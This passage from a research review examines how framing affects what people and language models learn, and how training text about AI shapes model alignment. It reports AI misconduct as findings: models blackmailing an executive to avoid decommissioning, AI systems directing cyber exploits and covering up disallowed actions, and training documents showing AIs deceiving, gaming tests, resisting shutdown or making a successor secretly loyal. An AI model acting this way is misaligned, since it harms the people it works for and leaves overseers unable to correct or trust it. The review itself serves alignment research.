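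*LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a 2026 news report, describes similar experiments with six false claims. Repeating the warnings many times or presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of a debunked conspiracy website did not remove the beliefs. Models trained on documents about the singer Ed Sheeran's supposed sprinting success still predicted that he would easily beat a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds. Even specific corrections, such as naming the real Olympic champion, reduced average belief only to 39.9%.

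Gradient alignment and selective retrieval both depend on training that shows which labels mark useful text. Slocum and colleagues' data didn't show this, so neither explanation gives a reason to expect a warning to work. They also don't explain why an instruction to pretend worked without such training.

Part of the difference is due to explaining away. A short warning doesn't reveal what a document will claim, so it may hardly raise the probability of the claim. An instruction to pretend makes the false answers likely when it includes the whole false account. But this doesn't explain why Slocum and colleagues' longer warning, which also summarised the false account, did no better than the short one.

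Slocum and colleagues' suggested explanation, absorption by a role, fits this comparison best. A warning gives the assistant no role to play, and the document below it still reads like the work of an ordinary reporter or textbook author. This would also explain why the instruction worked better in chats, where the assistant makes the false statements, than in documents written by someone else. A fiction label implies a storyteller but also failed, so the role may have to be one the assistant itself plays.

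Another test could distinguish the two explanations. After training the model on the chats, researchers could tell it to pretend again but leave the false account out of the prompt. If the model had learned the account as part of the role, it should be able to supply the details. It should be able to supply few more details than before training if the prompt had already made the answers predictable, leaving little to learn from them.

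## How framing affects what human readers learn

People sometimes recognise a warning and still absorb the false claim below it, much as language models can. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have studied how titles, assigned points of view, authors' names and warnings affect readers. Their experiments are designed much like those on models. Participants read the same passage under different frames, and researchers later test what the participants remember, believe or repeat.

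### Titles and points of view

In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played students a recorded passage that began "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." The procedure was washing clothes, but the passage never mentioned this. One group learned the topic before hearing the passage, another learned it immediately afterwards, and a third never learned it. The students rated how well they had understood the passage and then wrote down what they remembered:

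| When students learned the topic | Students | Understanding (1 to 7) | Ideas recalled, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| After the passage | 17 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Before the passage | 18 | 4.50 | 5.83 |

Knowing the topic in advance roughly doubled both scores. Learning it afterwards didn't help, even though those students also knew the topic when they tried to recall the passage. Knowing the topic must therefore have affected how students took in the passage, not just how they searched their memories later.

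Bransford and Johnson found the same pattern with a passage about a man who serenades a woman through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. Students who saw a picture of the scene before hearing the passage recalled 8.0 of 14 ideas, and those who saw it afterwards recalled 3.6. Students who heard the passage twice without the picture recalled 3.8.

Bransford and Johnson deliberately made it hard to tell what the words in these passages referred to. Most texts reveal their topic within a sentence or two, so a title should usually matter less.

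A frame can also affect which parts of a clear story people remember. James Pichert and Richard Anderson had students read about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's home. The house has a colour television and a coin collection, which would interest a burglar, and a leaky roof and a damp basement, which would matter more to a home buyer. The researchers told some students to read as a burglar and others as a home buyer, and gave a third group no point of view.

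An idea's importance from the assigned point of view strongly predicted whether students recalled it soon after reading. Among the ideas they recalled then, it also predicted which ones they still recalled a week later. Importance from the other points of view did not predict either result.

The same researchers then tested whether the neglected details were still in memory. In Anderson and Pichert (1977), *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, 39 students read the story as a burglar or a buyer and wrote down everything they could remember. Students reading as burglars recalled 66% of the ideas that mattered most to a burglar and 23% of those that mattered least. For buyers, the figures were 55% and 41%. Half the students then switched to the other point of view, and everyone tried to recall the story again.

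On the second attempt, students who switched point of view recalled an extra 7.1% of the information that had just become important. Those who kept their original point of view recalled 2.9% less of the equivalent information. The gain is small, about one idea per student. The students couldn't reread the story, so they must have stored some details that they failed to produce the first time. In a second experiment, all 16 students switched and the gain was 10%.

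Anderson and Pichert interviewed students after the second experiment and asked whether they had remembered these details all along but left them out as irrelevant. Nine of the twelve students who gave a clear answer said they had written down everything they could. Several described searching their memories differently after the switch. One remembered the television only when thinking about things to steal.

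In *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, Baillet and Keenan (1986) had some students change their point of view immediately after their first recall and others a week later. Those who changed immediately remembered more of what suited the new point of view. Those who changed a week later did not, and still recalled more of what had mattered while they were reading.

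### Who is supposed to have written it

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested how an author's reputation affected students in a history course at Yale. The students read four short articles, each with its supposed source named at the end. The same article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students answered questions about their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

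Whether students trusted the source made no measurable difference to how many facts they learned. Immediately after reading, students answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly when they trusted the source and 81.5% when they did not. After four weeks, the scores were 64.5% and 66.7%.

Opinions followed a different course. The figures below are the share of cases in which a student's opinion had moved towards the article's conclusion since before reading, minus the share in which it had moved away:

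| Supposed source | Immediately after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Distrusted | 6.6% | 14.0% |

Trusted sources initially changed more opinions, but this advantage had disappeared after a month. Even at first, it did not hold on every topic. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did.

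Psychologists call a delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted message the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggest that readers gradually stop thinking of the source when they think about the topic, even if they could remember it. At first their attitude is "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it", and later only the content comes to mind. Forgetting the source sooner than the content may not fully explain the effect, because more than half of the students in their study could still name a distrusted source after four weeks when asked.

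If this explanation is right, reminding people of the source should bring their doubt back. Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some participants of the source just before the delayed test. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) calculated in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* that agreement with the distrusted source fell by 0.21 standard deviations among participants who were reminded and rose by 0.11 among those who were not. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually vary.) The direction fits the prediction, but each change is small enough to be due to chance.

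Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports to find out when the sleeper effect occurs. On average, people who had a reason to distrust a message agreed with it slightly more over time, by 0.08 standard deviations. But people who had never received the message shifted by the same amount, so this is not evidence that the message became more persuasive. The most general finding is that the advantage of a good source fades, since agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who had a reason to trust the message.

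A true sleeper effect appeared only when the reason for distrust came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about it, for example because they read it more than once or the subject affected them. Under those conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. When the reason for distrust came first, the average change was between −0.06 and 0.02, even for able and motivated readers.

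One explanation, from Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues, is that what people read first affects them for longer, so a warning at the end loses its effect before the message does. Another is that readers who already distrust a source may not pay attention to its arguments, which leaves little to persuade them later.

A reason to distrust a message usually reduced its effect but did not eliminate it. Immediately after reading the message, people who had such a reason agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had not read it.

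### Warnings about false information

A false statement can continue to influence people's reasoning after a correction, even when they remember the correction. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) tested whether a warning beforehand prevents this. They gave 125 students a report of a minibus accident in 14 short messages. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly, and for four of the five groups the eleventh message corrected this. After a 15-minute break, the students answered 20 questions, such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old:

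| What the students read | Average number of answers using the false detail |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction | 4.04 |
| General warning, then correction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then correction | 2.12 |
| Correction that also named the real passengers, a college hockey team | 2.22 |

The general warning was only that the media don't always check facts before releasing them. The specific warning was that people often continue to rely on information after it has been corrected, and it included two examples. The specific warning worked about as well as telling students who the bus passengers really were, which let them replace the false detail.

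The correction alone had no statistically clear effect. The general warning significantly reduced reliance on the false detail only among students who remembered the correction.

In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues combined the specific warning with the correction about the hockey team. The average fell to 1.04, compared with 4.64 for students who got the warning but no correction. Still, 17 of 42 students used the false detail at least once. Students who had read from the start that the passengers were young never described them as old, so these answers must have come from the false detail.

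These warnings prepared students for a later correction but did not identify the false statement, so the results can't show how well people would resist a claim that they knew to be false as they read it. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* reports that warnings beforehand and corrections afterwards both reduced reliance on misinformation, but that corrections were generally more effective.

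### False facts in stories

A fiction label signals that the events did not happen, but people still learn facts about the real world from stories. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had participants read short stories and later take a general knowledge test. Participants answered more questions correctly when a story had stated the relevant fact. When a story had contained an error, such as calling St. Petersburg the capital of Russia, some participants gave that error as their answer.

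The participants usually knew they had read these answers in the stories. But reading the stories also made them more likely to believe they had known the answers beforehand, even when the answers were wrong.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, told some students that the stories might contain errors, but these students repeated as many errors as the others. The researchers then warned everyone and made some of the stories easier to read so that readers would have more attention for checking, but this did not reduce the errors they repeated either.

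Making readers check for errors after every sentence did help, though they still learned some of the errors. Dreyer (2013), summarizing the experiments, notes that readers later repeated about 5% of the errors they had caught while reading.

Remembering the source doesn't always protect readers from learning false information, either. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that only older children repeated story errors on a later test, even though they were better than younger children at remembering where they had heard something. *Memory of fictional information*, a 2023 review, argues that keeping track of sources can't fully explain how people separate fact from fiction.

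Readers can pick up errors from a story even when they already know the right answer. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested participants' general knowledge two weeks before giving them stories containing errors, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the light bulb. Participants later repeated some of these errors on questions they had answered correctly in the first test. The errors were about as likely to affect answers they had known as answers they had not.

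Readers still seem to take fiction labels into account. *Amazing but true*, a study of labels that present stories as true or invented, suggests that they rely more on factual stories when revising their ideas about reality. A fiction label is weak evidence against any particular background fact, because a novelist invents the characters but usually gets the capital of Russia right. It should be stronger evidence against the events of the plot, which may explain why this result differs from the earlier ones.

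### The framing effect in decisions

The best-known result about framing in psychology concerns what people choose rather than what they learn. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the 152 people in this group, 72% chose the certain option.

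Another group of 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die.

Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated this experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found a clear effect in the same direction, but it was about half as large, at 0.60 standard deviations compared with 1.13 in the original.

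In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the frame is the wording of the choice itself, and people respond while looking at it. The result shows that equivalent descriptions can lead to different decisions. Because participants don't read a framed passage and then take a test without the frame, the result isn't evidence about how a title or warning affects later memory or belief.

### Comparing readers with models

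When a frame appears matters for both people and models, but for different reasons. Bransford and Johnson's students gained nothing from a title given after the passage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliability tags had a weaker effect, or none, when they came after the statement, because a model predicts text only from what precedes it.

People can reconsider something they have already read. This apparently didn't help them understand an obscure passage when they learned its topic only afterwards, but it does let them use a late correction. Experiments on both people and models support putting a frame first when it explains the passage. The human evidence is more complicated when the frame casts doubt on the passage. Doubt raised at the end can have a strong effect at first and then fade, but corrections afterwards tend to work better than warnings beforehand.

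People and models are less alike in their memory for the source. The effect of a distrusted source on people fades as they stop connecting the source with what they read. A model's weights don't change between training and testing, so what it learned doesn't fade over weeks in this way. The frame disappears only because researchers remove it from the prompt.

The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments also kept affecting the model's answers when linear probes found no trace of the tag in its activity. If the probes were right, a source can have a lasting effect on a model even when the model's activity does not represent it. Hovland and Weiss found nearly the reverse in students, many of whom could still name the source after it had stopped affecting their opinions.

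The reminder in Kelman and Hovland's study is the closest human counterpart to testing a model with the frame restored, and Anderson and Pichert's change of perspective is a counterpart to testing it with the frame altered. Both kinds of test can reveal what an ordinary test misses. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, found that bad behaviour returned under prompts similar to the training prompt. But the effects in humans are much smaller, and the extra recall after a change of perspective was no longer available a week later.

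Hovland and Weiss also tested separately whether students had learned an article's facts and whether they accepted its conclusion. The source affected only acceptance. Experiments on models often don't separate the two, so when a model gives fewer answers based on a statement tagged as unreliable, it may have learned less of the statement or be less willing to use it. *Whose Facts Win?* measures which sources models prefer within a prompt, so it is closer to the students' first questionnaire than to the one four weeks later.

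The clearest similarity between human readers and language models is that general warnings often do less than one would expect. Marsh and Fazio's readers repeated errors even after a warning, and Slocum and colleagues' models learned plausible claims from documents with disclaimers. More specific information helped both readers and models but did not fully solve the problem. Ecker and colleagues' students relied less on a false detail about a bus's passengers when they were told who had really been on board, and corrections such as the name of the real Olympic champion lowered models' belief in false claims.

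Even this comparison has limits. The disclaimers on the models' documents stated that a document was false, whereas the warnings to story readers mentioned only that some errors might appear. Slocum and colleagues also trained each model on 40,000 documents about one claim, while the human participants read a handful of stories or one short report. Prior knowledge also seems to affect models and people differently. Warnings weakened models' belief in claims that strongly contradicted what the models already knew, but people in Fazio and colleagues' study picked up errors just as readily when they had known the correct facts beforehand.

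People can also do things while reading that a model can't do during ordinary training. They can stop at a strange sentence, reread the previous page, look up a claim, ask someone who knows, or decide that the author is joking. Training on a false claim pushes a model towards predicting it, even if the model could have identified it as false when asked. A trained model can check a document in its prompt in some of these ways, but this affects how it reads the document rather than what it learns in training.

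Readers don't always use these abilities, which may be why some of the human results so closely resemble those from models. After the warning, Marsh and Fazio's students could have questioned every sentence, but they learned fewer errors only when the task made them do so.

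## Whether models apply descriptions of AI to themselves

Training data for language models includes a lot of text about AI, such as science fiction, news reports and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A label on such text can shape a model's behavior only if the model applies descriptions of AI to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

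### From a chatbot's description to its behaviour

In Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiments, the prompt supplied this missing link by indicating which chatbot the model should answer as. The seven chatbots included Pangolin, which answers in German; Albatross, which answers incorrectly; and Aardvark, which answers a country's name with its calling code. The training text described their tasks but never showed a chatbot performing them, so the model had to turn a description into behaviour.

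In the one-document version, the prompt names the chatbot, so a single description contains everything the model needs. The largest GPT-3 scored 17% after training on 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". It scored at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies, and the researchers attribute the difference between that and its 2% score before training to noise in the scoring.

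The two-document version is harder because the prompt mentions only the company, so the model has to combine a document about who makes Pangolin with another about what Pangolin does. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, averaged 9%, but there were some clear successes. Under one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had connected the two documents.

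Larger models did better in both versions. With enough training text, even the smallest models could recall the chatbot descriptions as well as the largest, but they were worse at acting on them. This is partly because small models are also worse at the tasks when the instructions are in the prompt.

A description can also affect what a model later learns by trial and error. Berglund and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to write film reviews as a chatbot called Pangolin, rewarding it with up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German. The prompt didn't mention German. After 500 updates, a model that had read about Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time, while a model that hadn't never discovered the reward for German. The first model then also tended to answer in German when it played other chatbots.

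These prompts all referred to one particular chatbot. An ordinary assistant's prompt is much less specific, such as "You are an AI assistant", and its training text describes thousands of AIs that behave in different ways.

### Pretraining on well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this vague pointer is enough. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on about 50 billion. The models differed in what their training text said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove most documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% generated documents about AIs in high-stakes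 situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents took the form of news articles, research papers, film summaries and so on, and explained why the AI chose as it did.

The researchers then asked 4,174 questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. It separates questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, which the generated documents also covered, from questions based on a textbook, which they did not:

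| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

The first two rows suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes a model's choices worse, which Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment. But their filter also removed neutral writing about machine learning, so the comparison can't show that stories of dangerous AI are responsible. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than the filter, and they also worked when the training data wasn't filtered. Many describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so they give the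 model an example of what to do in a situation the filtered text hardly mentions.

### Whether the test resembled the training

Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind based on each article question, so a model might have learned the answers to particular scenarios without acquiring a general tendency.

The paper's main evidence against this objection comes from the textbook questions. No documents covered those scenarios, yet the rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%, so the tested model must have learned something that applies beyond individual scenarios. How far it applies is less clear, because a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about similar risks, such as deception and seeking power.

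Another of their experiments suggests that the resemblance matters. When they replaced the documents with fiction about kind AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the improvement was much smaller. They acknowledge that the original documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason. They also point out that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and that a small model may struggle to apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes decisions.

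The test is also easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure whether a model picks an obviously good option, not how it would act during a long task with real tools.

### What survives later training

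Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models in the same way, on more than 2 million conversations and then about 260,000 comparisons of better and worse answers. The advantage of the model that had read about well-behaved AIs shrank but remained large. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned action 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. The rate for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs rose slightly during post-training, from 9%. The researchers think it rose because the safety examples dealt mostly with users' harmful requests, not with an AI's own decisions.

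Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs was better aligned after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added such documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42% and 43% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary text. The timing of the documents seems to have reversed their effect, though each figure comes from a single training run.

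Training on documents about well-behaved AIs worked well even when it came late. The extra billion tokens of training included 500 million tokens of these documents, about a tenth of the amount used for the model trained on them throughout. After post-training, both models chose the misaligned action about 9% of the time when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents. Models trained on them scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

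Tice and colleagues also tested the models after further fine-tuning. Training on multiple-choice questions and Python code left the rates of misaligned choices roughly unchanged. Training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, however, produced emergent misalignment in all four models. None of the four kinds of pretraining text consistently reduced it, although models pretrained on text about good AIs had started out better aligned.

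### Documents about Claude's constitution

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from larger models and from a test in which the model must act. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes how they should act and why. The researchers generated documents that discuss the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and stories about AIs that behave in line with it. They trained models on this text and then on ordinary conversations.

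In the main test, the model works as an email agent for an organisation. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more text. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios.

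This partly answers the objection to Tice and colleagues' results, because the training text looked nothing like the test. It also contrasts with their disappointing results from fiction. The Claude models are more capable, which may help them apply a story to a new situation. Kutasov and colleagues also wrote many of their stories to show a character's reasoning as well as its actions. One set of about 12,000 stories showed AIs setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding it to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

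Models trained on text about the constitution did better than a comparison model at the start of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and throughout it.

Explanations also mattered when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, cut the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice. The most efficient training set showed Claude advising a user who faced a dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test, and it did better in a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

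Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging view from the same company seven months later, reporting in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Good results on blackmail don't rule out such incidents, because training can fix one kind of misbehaviour and leave others. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. They chose their documents and advice conversations as the best of many attempts because the effects carried over to new situations, so the results show what is possible more than what is typical. Teaching models the description first may make training more likely to carry over. Anthropic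 reports in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models generalise better from alignment training when they have already learned the content of their specification.

### The persona selection account

A common explanation for these results is that pretraining teaches a model to produce many characters, or *personas*, and later training selects one of them to be the assistant. Anthropic's version, called the persona selection model, draws on ideas that many others have discussed. Anthropic offers it as a possible reason why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs.

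The weighted sum that described the Norwegian geese can express this account too, with characters, c, in place of sources:

p(action | prompt) = sum over c of p(action | prompt, c) × p(c | prompt)

Suppose a model knows only two kinds of AI character, a trustworthy assistant that blackmails people 1% of the time and a film villain that does so 80% of the time. If a prompt about an AI facing shutdown gives them equal weight, the model chooses blackmail about 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.80). If training reduces the villain's weight to 0.1, the rate falls to about 9%, although the model can still play the villain as well as before. Documents about well-behaved AIs could lower the rate in this way or by changing how the characters themselves behave. Tice and colleagues' results don't distinguish between the two.

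Kutasov and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain the blackmail. At the time, Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools on its own. They think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since a different name should weaken the influence of the character that safety training had shaped. Emergent misalignment also fits, because a character who gives reckless medical advice probably has other faults.

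The account is hard to test because almost any behaviour belongs to some character. To test it, researchers would have to predict from the pretraining text which traits will change together. The account would then lose support if traits changed separately even though they go together in every character the model has read about, or if reinforcement learning produced new behaviour that no character in the text displays. It would also lose support if changing what a model reads about AI affected the assistant no more than changing what it reads about other subjects.

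Some existing results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the account, in which training only changes how much weight a model gives each character. If that were right, including text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining should not have made Tice and colleagues' model better aligned after post-training. A defender could reply that the model had learned to recognise the bad character more clearly, which made it easier to avoid. But the account could then explain either outcome, so it did not predict the one that occurred.

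Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, show that training a model on documents about people can also change its behavior. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about users of AI assistants. Each set of documents covered the same tasks and settings, but one presented most users as trying to help others and another presented them as trying to exploit others. Models trained on the exploitative version attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. They also became less trusting in a game in which a player sends money to a partner, who may return some of it. When a record of ten past exchanges showed that the partner had exploited others, these models sent 8 cents out of $10 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

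The models' beliefs about users still shifted when the researchers rewrote the documents to leave out how the assistant behaved. The differences in belief and trust also largely remained when the researchers limited how far the models' internal activity could move from a pattern associated with their usual assistant character. This suggests that the same character had come to expect worse of people. A description of the world can therefore change how an assistant acts without describing the assistant, and an apparent change in persona may sometimes be a change in the same persona's beliefs.

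### Changed behaviour and changed self-description

A model's *self-concept* is what it says and implicitly assumes about what it is and how it behaves. Training can change what a model does, what it says about itself, or both. Berglund and colleagues' small models could describe Pangolin but couldn't act like it. A model can also behave in a way that it can't describe.

A single change inside a model can sometimes alter both its behaviour and how it describes itself. In earlier research, Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky options without labelling them as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated this with the open model Gemma 3 12B and examined what fine-tuning had added to its internal activity. The addition had almost the same direction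 at every word they checked, including the words of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model that had learned to choose safe options, this direction was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

When Wang and colleagues trained a single direction of this kind and added it to the original model, its self-reports changed just as they had after fine-tuning. A model can therefore describe itself as a risk-taker without having observed its own choices, because a general push towards the idea of risk can affect both the choices and the description. They found similar directions in tasks about unnamed cities and mathematical functions, but did not study models trained on text about AI.

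In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the models' stated trust and expectations were not a reliable guide to their behavior. Models trained on the exploitative documents reported less trust in people on a questionnaire, yet they sent more money to strangers than the original Qwen model did. (In a second model, OLMo, they sent less.) When the partner was an AI user with a good record, models trained on the helpful documents and models trained on the exploitative ones expected almost the same return, about $15, but those trained on the helpful documents sent $8.60 and the others sent $3.70.

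Tice and colleagues' questions fall between the two kinds of measure. They are worded as "What do you do?", but the model only picks a letter, so its answer is closer to a prediction about an AI assistant than to an action. The blackmail test measures conduct more directly, although its scenario is fictional.

Kutasov and colleagues measured both knowledge and conduct. Across their experimental models, those that gave better answers to open questions about Claude's values also tended to blackmail less, so the documents had usually changed conduct along with knowledge. But the models reported different beliefs when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The researchers take this as a sign that the models didn't fully identify with Claude. The difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed in their tests.

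## Ways to frame what models read about AI

If a model takes some of its character from what it reads about AI, a developer could remove the worst of that text. In *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI* (2025), Turner warned that a powerful model trained to predict a post about powerful models having bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. But in a forum discussion of Tice and colleagues' results, the user Jozdien pointed out that text about AI also teaches a model which actions people object to. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often, but if it discovers it in training anyway, it has less context for judging what it has done and may generalise worse. Tice and colleagues replied that they don't expect to recommend filtering, partly because people will want models that understand AI when they ask for help with safety research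 or policy.

Framing could let a developer keep a text but change what the model learns from it. Researchers have proposed marking text about other AIs with a special token, adding comments in the assistant's own voice, and teaching the reasons for good behaviour before giving examples of it. All three have some experimental support, but none of the experiments placed framing before text about other AIs and then measured the model's self-concept.

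### A special token for other AIs

In the first proposal, a developer adds a new token to the model's vocabulary and puts it before every document about some other AI, such as a film villain or a chatbot that went wrong. Text about the assistant never has the token. The model can then learn to expect deceptive machines after the token without expecting them elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a new token instead of a phrase because it has no earlier associations and developers can stop the model from producing it.

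The case for this proposal extrapolates from related results. Slocum and colleagues' document marker made models bring up an implanted topic less often, though they could still state the claim when asked. A developer would want roughly the same effect for stories about bad AIs. Riché and Warncke also found that a trait can become tied to a fixed, arbitrary prompt. But Africa and Holmes' untrained words worked in training that also included examples of good behaviour under other prompts, so a token for other AIs would probably also need plenty of unmarked text about an assistant that behaves well.

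The closest test used O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine token. Some of their documents showed AIs in quarantine mode deceiving people, gaming their tests and protecting themselves from shutdown. These documents later reduced the spread of risky advice, although they weren't about advice. But plain English mentions of a special mode brought much of the bad behaviour back. The documents also described AIs that behave well outside the mode, so they tied bad behaviour to a situation rather than to a different AI. No one has yet tested whether a token can separate the assistant from other AIs.

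Tice and colleagues tried the reverse. They used a token to name a good character, then told the model it was that character. The idea came from Alex Turner and Alex Cloud. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron describes their plan for a billion tokens of stories about a benevolent helper who loves humanity and keeps to Anthropic's constitution under pressure. The helper is named only by an obscure symbol. A reader pointed out that an online subculture already used the symbol, and the researchers said they would use a new token instead.

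*Special Persona Training* describes stories with settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, each illustrating three principles from the constitution. Tice and colleagues added 28,872 of these stories, about 346 million tokens, to a model's midtraining. When the prompt told this model that it was the character, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Their main documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned actions much more.

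Even the small improvement may not come from the token, because the model also trained on text with most mentions of AI removed. That filtering lowered the misalignment rate even without any stories, so a fair comparison would be with the model trained on filtered text and no stories.

Tice and colleagues explain the stories' weak effect the same way they explain the weak results of their other fiction, chiefly that the main documents were closer to the test and had less plot. In the forum discussion, the researchers estimated that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave as the main documents did. To separate these explanations, they would need stories and main documents written from the same source material. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, took the stories' weak effect as a sign that much of the main result came from closeness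 to the test.

The trial was relevant to self-concept because the prompt told the model what it was, but it measured only choices between two options. *Special Persona Training* also objects that telling a deployed model it is an angelic being would probably confuse it. A commenter suggested keeping the angel as a metaphor for the model's real situation, for example by describing the model as a spirit that humanity summoned with a great circle of silicon.

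Jozdien raised a different objection to building an unrelated character from scratch. Recent training text includes records of well-behaved assistants, such as Claude 3 Opus, and a developer who moves the model away from everything called AI loses those examples too.

### Comments in the assistant's own voice

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues left harmful text in the training data and added the assistant's reaction to it. They started with about 500 million documents (500 billion tokens) and used a classifier to score each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They selected every document scoring 3 or more and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of the documents.

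For each selected document, another model read the text up to a random point and wrote a comment on it, guided by a constitution the researchers had written. The comment judges the text in the first person and cites relevant articles of the constitution. The researchers inserted it where the model had stopped reading, after a special token that marks the assistant's voice. The comments average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the training text.

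A comment like this differs from the frames in most of the earlier experiments because it follows the passage it is about. Let x₁ be the text before the comment, a the assistant token, r the comment and x₂ the rest of the document. The researchers mask only the assistant token, so the loss is

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(r | x₁, a) − log p(x₂ | x₁, a, r)

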